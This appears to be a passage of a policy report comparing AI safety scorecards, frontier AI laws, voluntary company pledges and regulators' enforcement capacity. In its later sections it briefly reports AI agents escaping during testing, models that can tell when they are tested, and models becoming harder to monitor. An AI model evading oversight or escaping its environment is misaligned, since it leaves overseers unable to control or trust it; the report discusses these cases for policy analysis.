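The other pillars are only partly about preventing AI catastrophes. In the pillar on laws and policy frameworks, Zeng and colleagues credited Thailand for its Cybersecurity Act, Saudi Arabia for its Anti-Cyber Crime Law and the United States for a 2015 Senate bill on sharing information about cyber threats. They acknowledged that most of the laws they counted focus on cybersecurity and information security. They described this pillar as evaluating the "completeness and effectiveness" of laws, but they surveyed public information, which can show that a law exists and is little help in judging whether it works. The research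 pillar counts papers on privacy and data security alongside papers on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

Argentina came thirteenth, just ahead of Italy, although it had not taken part in any of the ten international activities the index tracks. The index credited it with a national AI safety institution, the Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, which is a part of the security ministry that uses AI to fight crime. The unit would turn up in a search for institutions with "AI" and "security" in their names, but it does not work on the safety of frontier models.

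The World Internet Conference's assessment improves on this index by excluding general cybersecurity and data-protection laws, requiring records of enforcement for some indicators, and dropping the total score. Six of the index's eleven authors, including Zeng, also belonged to the writing group of the Conference's 2026 report.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) comes closer to the seven criteria. It lists 15 goals for a government that wants to learn about AI risks, and checks Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US against them. The goals include independent risk assessments, security measures, reporting of computing power, shutdown procedures, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. All seven jurisdictions had substantial room for improvement. The comparison measures whether a government is set up to find out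 about dangers, so a state could meet every goal and still let a developer release a model known to be dangerous. The comparison also predates California's SB 53 and the start of the EU's duties for general-purpose models.

### Measuring legal force

Scorecards that count documents can give very different results from those that count duties. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts individual provisions on systemic risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents. It defines middle powers, which include the EU, as jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but influence how others' models are used.

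Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas. Eleven had provisions in all four, though only five had more than one in each. Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to evaluate their models. Almost all of the bodies that evaluate models lacked the power to act on what they found. A tracker that recorded only whether a country had addressed each topic would make most of these jurisdictions look well prepared.

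Schwab and colleagues also found nearly four times as many prohibitions on what people do with a system as on what a system can do. Regulators usually can't enforce a prohibition on use until someone has used a system harmfully.

The paper is a working draft, and it leaves out the United States and China, which build most of the leading models. It is therefore more useful for judging how well other countries can protect themselves than for judging how the riskiest developers behave. Its method is still the better one for comparing states, because it separates what rules exist on paper from how much force they have.

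Prabhakar and colleagues apply a similar separation to eight jurisdictions, including the United States and China. They score all of a country's official instruments together, as of a stated date, against written descriptions of each score level, and cite a provision for every judgment. Singapore, for instance, can score high for describing a safe practice in detail but low on whether the practice is mandatory. Japan's AI Promotion Act is a statute but contains no fines for companies. They exclude national wealth and computing power from the policy score, and state that it covers what a policy provides on paper and does not estimate enforcement or outcomes.

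They also show how a technical choice can decide a country's result. They would either exclude state laws from the American portfolio or analyse them separately. The World Internet Conference's assessors may count state and provincial rules, with a note on where they apply. The main American laws on catastrophic AI risk are those of California and New York, so the United States, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, has binding rules under one method and almost none under the other. Neither choice is obviously wrong, since California's law binds the developers located there but a later federal government could try to override it.

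General readiness indices are less relevant to catastrophic risk. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) notes that some emphasise innovation and investment, while others assess ethics, governance or skills. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index assesses whether 195 governments can use AI for public benefit. The International Monetary Fund's index scores 142 economies on digital infrastructure, workforce, innovation, and regulation and ethics, according to the World Internet Conference. A country could raise its score on either index by building data centres and training engineers, which may be good policy but does not make frontier AI safer. The *Global Index for AI Safety* takes its framework from *AGILE Index 2025* (Lu and colleagues, 2025), which uses 43 indicators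 to assess AI governance in general.

### Missing evidence and interested authors

The World Internet Conference's assessors record a "no" when they find no evidence in the sources they searched. They warn that an arrangement may exist anyway, but the country still drops a tier. A low tier can therefore mean weak governance, secretive governance or a badly organised website. This is a bigger problem for catastrophic risk than for most subjects, because a country has good reasons to keep quiet about how it protects model weights, what its intelligence agencies know about a developer, or which dangerous capabilities its testers found. Governments also differ in how much they publish. Prabhakar and colleagues note that information on enforcement in China is not equally public across sectors.

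Schwab and colleagues handle this better. They record an absence only after confirming it, and they had people who know the jurisdictions help verify the findings. This takes much more work per country and would still miss a secret arrangement.

The scorers' connections are another concern. The World Internet Conference is based in Beijing, according to its *Report on the Evaluation Indicator Framework of Digital-intelligence Government Governance* (2026). A University of Cambridge researcher co-led its assessment, but the writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference itself. The listed contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax, and several indicators depend on what a country's companies publish. Zeng and colleagues received funding for the 2025 index from a Chinese national science programme and Beijing's municipal science commission.

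The results show no crude favouritism towards the scorers' own country. Zeng and colleagues put China third, behind the US and the UK. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), based at Fudan University in Shanghai, released an index at the 2026 World AI Conference that put the US first and China second. Bias is more likely to enter through the choice of indicators. The Fudan index gave China 71.4 points against an average of 39.3 and ranked it first on inclusiveness. It put the UK in a second tier with scores between 45 and 58, whereas Zeng and colleagues' 2025 index had the UK almost level with the US. The two teams measured different things under similar names, and a reader who saw only one ranking could not tell how much it depended on what was measured. Western scorers can favour their own governments in the same way, by rewarding the institutions they know best.

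Chinese authorship matters less when the scoring rules are public, because a sceptic can reapply them. The overlap in authorship matters more. Many of the same people made the 2025 index, the AGILE Index and the 2026 assessment, so agreement among the three would be weak confirmation.

### Do preparedness scores predict outcomes?

No one can check an AI scorecard against catastrophes, but COVID-19 provided a test of a scorecard for epidemic preparedness. In October 2019, a few months before the disease spread around the world, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries using 140 questions that researchers answered from public information. The AI scorecards use a very similar method.

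The Global Health Security Index did poorly in early comparisons with COVID-19 outcomes. It ranked the US first with 83.5 points out of 100 and New Zealand 35th with 54.0. By the end of 2020, the US had recorded roughly 350,000 COVID-19 deaths, more than 1,000 per million people, and New Zealand had recorded 25, about five per million. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses among Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development countries* (Abbey et al., 2020) found that the index overrated some high scorers and underrated some countries with lower scores. *Rethinking pandemic preparation* (Aitken et al., 2020) found that countries rated as better prepared reported more cases and deaths.

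These comparisons had two serious flaws. High-scoring countries tend to have older populations, which COVID-19 killed at far higher rates. They also tend to test more and keep better death records, so some countries that seemed to do well had only undercounted their deaths. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) tried to correct for both problems, using data from 177 countries up to September 2021. It still found no meaningful link between preparedness indices and infection or fatality rates. Trust in government and between people predicted infection rates better than the indices did.

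Ledesma and colleagues (2023) did find the expected relationship, in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality standardised for under-reporting and age structure*. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, which include many deaths from the virus that were not attributed to it. For each country, they calculated the ratio of excess deaths to the number it would have had if people of each age had died at the rates of a reference country. After adjusting for national income, they found that countries with higher index scores had lower ratios (regression coefficient −0.21, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.35 to −0.08).

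This result deserves some weight, but not a lot. It held with modelled excess deaths from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, but not with estimates from the World Health Organization and The Economist, which rely more on reported deaths. Some of the people who built the index also co-wrote the study. Detection of outbreaks had a coefficient of only −0.09, while the risk environment, which includes political stability and infrastructure, had −0.30. So the index's measure of general conditions in a country was more closely associated with survival than its measure of a specific epidemic skill. If AI were similar, a scorecard that mostly counts AI-specific documents might miss much of what lowers risk.

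The corrections were possible only because millions of people had died and statisticians could estimate how many. AI researchers have no such data. Incident counts are the obvious substitute, but they depend on how thoroughly each country records its failures, as the early COVID-19 death counts did. In the 2025 index, Zeng and colleagues lower a country's score when it has more AI safety incidents in a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They report that the monitor lists about 21.8 times as many incidents of all kinds for 2024 as for 2022. Much of that rise may come from more AI use and more press attention.

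COVID-19 killed people in the countries whose preparedness the index had scored, but a copied AI model can do harm in any country. Even accurate counts of AI deaths by country would therefore not show which government had failed to prevent them.

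## Do binding rules change what AI developers do?

Binding rules have probably changed what frontier developers publish. There is much less evidence that they have changed which models developers train, how thoroughly developers test them or whether they hold any back, partly because the rules are so new. The EU's systemic-risk duties, the oldest of these rules, have applied only since August 2025, and nothing in the New York or Illinois laws takes effect before January 2027.

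### Force without detail, and detail without force

A rule has legal force if breaking it has legal consequences. Rules often have legal force without specifying precisely what a developer must do, or the reverse.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, twenty companies made demanding but non-binding promises. According to Zhang and colleagues, the signatories said they would assess a model's risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They would set thresholds above which a severe risk was intolerable, and they would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below them. California's SB 53 is legally binding, but it has no equivalent of that last promise, because it leaves each large developer to set its own safeguards. Schwab and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the middle powers, where careful definitions of general-purpose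 AI appear mostly in guidance and strategy documents and have little practical effect.

Detail matters more once a rule is binding, because companies have to guess how a court will interpret a vague duty. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the state's RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected in a memorandum to broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The legislature then rewrote the Act to match California's law.

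A law can also be binding and detailed but apply to no one. South Korean officials called the safety duties in their AI Basic Act a world first when the Act took effect in January 2026, although the EU's duties were almost six months old by then. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that the government believed no existing model, in Korea or abroad, met the criteria for those duties. The criteria include training with more than 10²⁶ operations, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Schwab and colleagues use the same compute threshold, taken from SB 53, to decide which countries host a frontier developer, and they count the United States and China. So some models have presumably crossed that threshold, and Korea's other criteria,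 or its way of counting operations, must exclude them.

### What the law now requires

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Providers of general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | 2 August 2025 |
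| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model | 1 January 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Operators of AI systems above 10²⁶ operations that meet further criteria | Identify, assess and reduce risks; run a risk-management system | 22 January 2026, with fines mostly deferred for at least a year |
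| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Close to California's, but the framework must describe the developer's practices "in detail" | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | File a disclosure statement; publish and follow a framework; hire an independent auditor every year | Statement from 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |

The AI Act gives little detail on how to evaluate a model or reduce its risks. The Code of Practice, which thirteen independent experts drew up and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies that detail. Providers that sign it have less administrative work and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Providers that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Code is therefore less voluntary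 than the Seoul promises were.

SB 53 took effect three months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The text in AGORA lists the ten subjects a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, the use of outside evaluators, the protection of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. With each new or substantially modified model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators.

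Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires large AI developers to undergo independent audits, which California and New York do not require, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as a significant step. A developer that qualifies as large only after the start date has 90 days before the duty applies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

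The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version that predates the governor's signature, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars audit fees that depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, states whether the developer has substantially complied and describes any material deviations. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. In that version, the duty to have a framework also begins in 2028. A developer could comply with a federal law instead of the Illinois one, but only if the federal law also required independent audits.

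The audit checks compliance, not the quality of the framework, so a developer with a lax one could pass every year.

Korea's law has the lightest consequences of the five. Officials can fine a company only if it ignores an order to correct a breach, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300. The ministry in charge wanted the law's grace period to have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", according to *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

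### How voluntary promises have fared

In 2023 the White House obtained safety promises from leading AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen of the companies on what they had publicly done to keep those promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, each scored at least 60 per cent.

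Some of this spread may reflect secrecy, since a company that kept a promise without saying so would lose points. But the White House is partly to blame for the uncertainty, because many of the promises were too vague to tell what would count as keeping them, and it set up no way to monitor the companies or tell the public what they had done.

The Seoul promises had a similar problem, even where companies published the safety frameworks they had promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks published after the summit against 65 weighted criteria, which draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored low, though Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this may be natural in so young a field. More worryingly, they found the commitments too vague for an outsider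 to predict what a company will decide, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

Developers have weakened or dropped some of their clearer promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development of a model if it lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four companies had made their pledges depend on what competitors do.

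A competitor clause has some logic. A developer that pauses alone loses customers and staff, and if its rivals carry on, the world gains little safety. Every developer might prefer a general pause to a race and still race, because none of them can rely on the others to stop. Goodwill doesn't solve this problem, but a law that applied to all of them could, at least within its own jurisdiction. I think that is the best argument for binding rules.

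SB 53 is not such a law. It had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic changed its policy. Under it, a large developer may weaken its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public would learn about the change, and perhaps the embarrassment would deter some companies.

The US has no comprehensive federal AI law, and the federal government has relied mostly on voluntary arrangements. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 directed agencies to create a voluntary framework under which the government would see certain frontier models 30 days before wider release. *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports that the window was 90 days until industry objected.

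On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. If he does, and if the auditors publish what they find, the accord will fix one fault of the 2023 commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but like Anthropic's pause pledge, it has no legal force.

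### Before and after the deadlines

Developers acted somewhat differently as SB 53 and the EU duties arrived, as would be expected if law changes conduct. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as US and EU compliance deadlines approached. The other four companies in its index (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek from China, and Mistral from France) had published no full framework.

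All five companies in the first group are American or have an American owner, so California can regulate them easily. But the gap between the groups is older than the law, so the law did not create it. According to SB 53's preamble, the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, and the only problem was that some reported inconsistently or too little. The three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had still published no frameworks by late 2025. The legislature required what the leading companies were already doing, which made the law easier to pass and its effect harder to detect.

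The Code of Practice allows another comparison because some companies refused to sign it. Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign, complaining that the Code included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Two weeks later xAI said it would sign the safety and security chapter, but it left out the chapters on transparency and copyright (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were not on the list.

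Whether a company signed the EU's AI code of practice is a poor guide to its grade from the Future of Life Institute. Meta refused to sign and rose from sixth place to fourth between the institute's last two indexes. xAI signed the chapter that matters for catastrophic risk and fell from fourth to seventh. Mistral signed the whole code and came last of nine. The grades are the judgements of a panel of seven experts, and the institute campaigns for stricter AI policy. Mistral could also have a framework that it has shown only to regulators.

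A few other things limit what any such comparison can show:

- The deadlines coincided with a jump in capability. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. A company that has just built something like that has its own reasons to rewrite its safety framework.
- There are very few frontier developers. A fair test would need similar companies, some under the law and some outside it, and the companies outside it differ from the others in nationality, size and capability all at once.
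- Companies can act before a law starts, or lobby for a law that fits them. Comparing conduct before and after the start date then misses the law's effect in one case and invents an effect in the other.
- A published framework is not conduct. The institute found that the new ones sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority to decide. At xAI no procedure connected crossing a threshold with the decision to release a model.

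Better evidence would be a case where a developer delayed a model or added a safeguard because one of these laws required it. Companies have little reason to publicize such decisions. The Illinois audit reports, which describe material deviations, may be the first documents where outsiders can look for them.

### Objections to binding rules

AI changes faster than statutes, so a law may keep requiring tests that are no longer informative. A statute that named a particular benchmark in 2024 might well be useless by now, since the strongest models score near the maximum on many benchmarks. None of the laws in the table depends on a named test, but they do lock in a compute threshold.

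*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) defends such thresholds because governments often learn what a model can do only after its training, when someone could already steal it. Belfield expects the threshold to rise over time so that it catches only a few systems. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The objection therefore has some force against the thresholds but little against the duties.

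Strict rules might also push developers abroad, but this depends on what triggers the rules. The EU's duties apply to models on the European market wherever developers trained them, so a company that moved its laboratory would still have to comply or give up its European customers. The Illinois bill likewise covers anyone who develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly in the state. Belfield goes further and suggests making access to advanced chips conditional on accepting oversight, since developers cannot train frontier models without those chips. Rules that apply only to models on the market would still not cover a company that trained a model in a country with lax rules and used it only internally there.

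The objection I find hardest to dismiss is that binding rules mostly produce paperwork. Schwab and colleagues report a version of it from Christoph (2026), who compares the AI Act with the EU's data protection law. That law changed firms' behaviour around the world because rebuilding their data systems once was cheaper than running two sets. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give Europeans more documentation, without changing how it builds the model, which is the expensive part.

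In reply, Iradukunda (2025), whom Schwab and colleagues also cite, points out that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself. Customising a model for each market is costly, so companies that sign will probably follow the Code everywhere. Both views may be right, but about different duties. A summary of training data is a document, so a developer can write one for Europe alone. Security for the weights has to hold everywhere the developer keeps a copy, so Europe cannot have a separate version. Risk assessment falls in between, because a company can do it to learn about the risks or only to fill in a form.

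SB 53 also makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own published framework. Previously, a developer that did so risked only bad publicity.

### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

Britain's oil and gas regulators have much longer experience with rules that set goals instead of listing steps. On 6 July 1988, gas exploded on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha, and 167 people died. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that workers had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, criticised both the operator's safety management and the government's inspections, which had been too superficial to find the faults.

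Until then, regulations had largely prescribed equipment and procedures, and inspectors checked for them. Cullen recommended that operators instead produce a safety case for each installation, a written argument that they have identified the major hazards and reduced the risk from them as far as is reasonably practicable. Regulations made safety cases compulsory in 1992. The operator chooses how to reduce the risk, but it may not run the installation until the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, has accepted the case.

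No British platform has had a disaster on that scale since, but none had had one before 1988 either, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The government also made other changes at about the same time. It moved offshore safety out of the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production. In 1989, well before the safety-case regulations, it ordered operators to fit emergency shutdown valves on pipelines. That was a prescriptive rule of the old kind, and it addressed one of the reasons the fire on Piper Alpha had burned so fiercely. When engineers already know how to fix a problem, requiring the fix is quicker than asking companies to argue that their platforms are safe.

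A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and treated the work as a box-ticking exercise.

Belfield proposes something similar for AI. A developer would submit a structured case that a planned training run is acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators do for their plants, and regulators might eventually have to approve it before training began. The American state laws also leave the methods to the company, but they do not require it to show that the remaining risk is low. Its framework describes how it approaches risk, and no official has to accept the document before the company trains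 or releases a model. The limited offshore evidence therefore supports a kind of rule that none of the three states has adopted.

It may also be too early for AI developers to write a convincing case. An offshore engineer can draw on decades of data about leaks, ignition and valve failures. Nobody has comparable data on how often a model evades its overseers, and tests are an uncertain substitute because models can increasingly tell when they are being tested. An official reviewing such a case would need to know enough to recognize an argument that is well written but unsound.

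## What enforcement capacity does a regulator need?

A regulator can enforce a rule if it can discover a breach and make the developer correct it. This requires technically competent staff, access to models and internal records, penalties large enough to affect a firm's decisions, speed, and independence from industry and ministers. The European Commission's AI Office has had most of the necessary legal powers since August 2026, but it meets fewer of the other requirements.

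### What inspections achieve

California's workplace safety agency picked some of its inspection targets at random from lists of workplaces in hazardous industries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. The random selection matters because inspectors usually go where something has already gone wrong. The workplaces they visit are therefore more dangerous than average, and a simple comparison would make inspections look harmful.

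Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The inspected firms showed no detectable loss of jobs or sales, and they were no more likely to close. Both groups were under the same law, so the difference came from the inspections. This is unusually good evidence that enforcement reduces harm beyond what the rule achieves by itself.

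The lessons of workplace safety inspections apply only partly to frontier AI. An inspector can recognize an unguarded saw, but nobody has an equally reliable list of what a dangerous model looks like. Workplace injuries are also common enough to count, unlike AI catastrophes. Checks that don't wait for an accident are still valuable. There are so few frontier AI firms that a regulator can visit all of them, and could choose at random which of their safety claims to verify.

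### How many people, and who

The European Commission's AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, gave these figures in a parliamentary reply and said that most of the unit had technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36. At the end of July, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Two months later, the New York Times still counted only about 40 people in the safety unit (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026), so the new staff may have joined other units or may not have started.

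| Body | People | Money | Can it compel access to a model? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 140, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit (2026) | No extra money planned in the EU's 2021–2027 budget | Yes, since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | About £66 million (2025–26) | No | None |
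| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No current official figure | Up to $10 million for its predecessor (fiscal 2024) | No | None |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | No official figure for AI work | No official figure for AI work | Yes, before a public launch | 5% of turnover, under the data-protection law |

The British institute has more technical staff than the EU's safety unit but no power to make a developer do anything. The American center, part of the Commerce Department, also relies on voluntary agreements.

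The think tank Pour Demain recommended that the EU AI Office have at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Pour Demain campaigns for stricter enforcement, but the office did start with few resources. In 2024 the Commission planned for about 100 staff, 20 of them transferred internally, and told staff representatives not to count on additional financing, according to minutes seen by Euronews (2024). EU pay scales also slow hiring because potential recruits can earn far more in industry, as Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reported. The office recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds, but Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that it still lacked a head of the safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. It has since hired Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist,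 as lead scientific adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports its work, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Forty people may be enough to supervise the 5 to 15 providers that the chairs of the EU's Code of Practice expected. That is three to eight officials for each provider, whereas the American agency responsible for offshore drilling in 2010 had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. Keeping officials' knowledge current is the harder problem. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and they can learn the plant over several years, but a developer would retire an AI model before an official had studied it for that long.

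### Access, and the danger of delegation

Before August 2026, the European Commission could access models only if companies let it. In May, OpenAI offered access to a new model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not covered access to its Mythos model, according to Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026). A spokesperson said the Commission would secure access, if needed, once its powers began (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). A tester that depends on goodwill, as the British and American institutes do, has a reason to avoid offending the company it is testing.

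The Commission may now demand access and, AP reports, may also interview a company's staff. But it was still building its own secure test environments in September, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until those are ready and staffed, it will have to rely heavily on what developers tell it.

Regulators have long handled this problem by delegating checks to the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees certify parts of a design on its behalf, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX. One system on the aircraft, MCAS, could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA certification engineers later told the US Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known about the change.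 Faulty sensor readings triggered the system on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

American air travel became far safer during the decades in which the FAA relied on delegation, so delegation alone was not the mistake. But the FAA had lost track of which part of the design it needed to review itself, and the people doing the checking worked for Boeing, which was in a hurry. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the delegated staff who responded reported undue pressure.

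This probably carries over to AI better than the workplace study does. Frontier developers also know far more than their regulators, and they change their models faster than Boeing changes aircraft. The AI Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, as the signatories of an open letter to EU leaders complained in November. The signatories, who included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The FAA had detailed standards against which a delegate could check a part, but no regulator has comparable standards for a model's tendency to evade control.

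### The Commission's first four months

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request documents, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce a risk and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. By early December it had announced no fines or formal proceedings against any provider of a general-purpose model.

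The EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information to providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models in August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first to 24 August. Some other accounts give later dates, but Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the office, describes the office's approach until then as very cooperative. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but a provider that answers with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine.

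Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other asked more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data about copyright and transparency. The total number of requests therefore overstates how much of this activity bears on catastrophic risk. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Dagens PS that the Commission should resist putting all its enforcement resources into cybersecurity and loss of control.

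The more serious case is the summer's break-ins by agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to a report carried by Euronext. In the autumn the Commission asked them how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected the EU, and how they had changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission received the answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings soon but might wait until January 2027 (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*).

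Even a well-staffed regulator might lose in court. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape during testing, because of its research exemption. Bloomberg's sources suggest treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the courts reject that reading, the regulator will have no breach to enforce against, however many staff it has.

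Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission is timid, but its record under other laws suggests it will be slow. It opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X, in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later. At that rate, a decision on the 2026 break-ins would come around the end of 2028, when the models involved will be largely obsolete.

A regulator needs some way to require temporary precautions before it has finished proving a breach, because a disaster can happen in the meantime. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the aircraft might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and the second crash came 132 days after the first. About the same amount of time passed between the attack in July and the Commission receiving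 OpenAI's answers.

### What a fine has to cost

A fine deters a company if the expected cost of breaking a rule exceeds the gain. Suppose a firm has a worldwide turnover of €50 billion. Its maximum fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models is 3 per cent of that, or €1.5 billion. If the firm sees a 10 per cent chance of that fine, its expected cost is €150 million.

Now assume that skipping some safety work would let the firm release a model a month early, and that the extra month is worth €300 million in profit. The firm comes out €150 million ahead by breaking the rule. Two changes would remove the incentive:

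- The chance of the fine could rise above 20 per cent, since 0.2 × €1.5 billion = €300 million.
- The fine could rise above €3 billion, or 6 per cent of turnover, with the chance still at 10 per cent.

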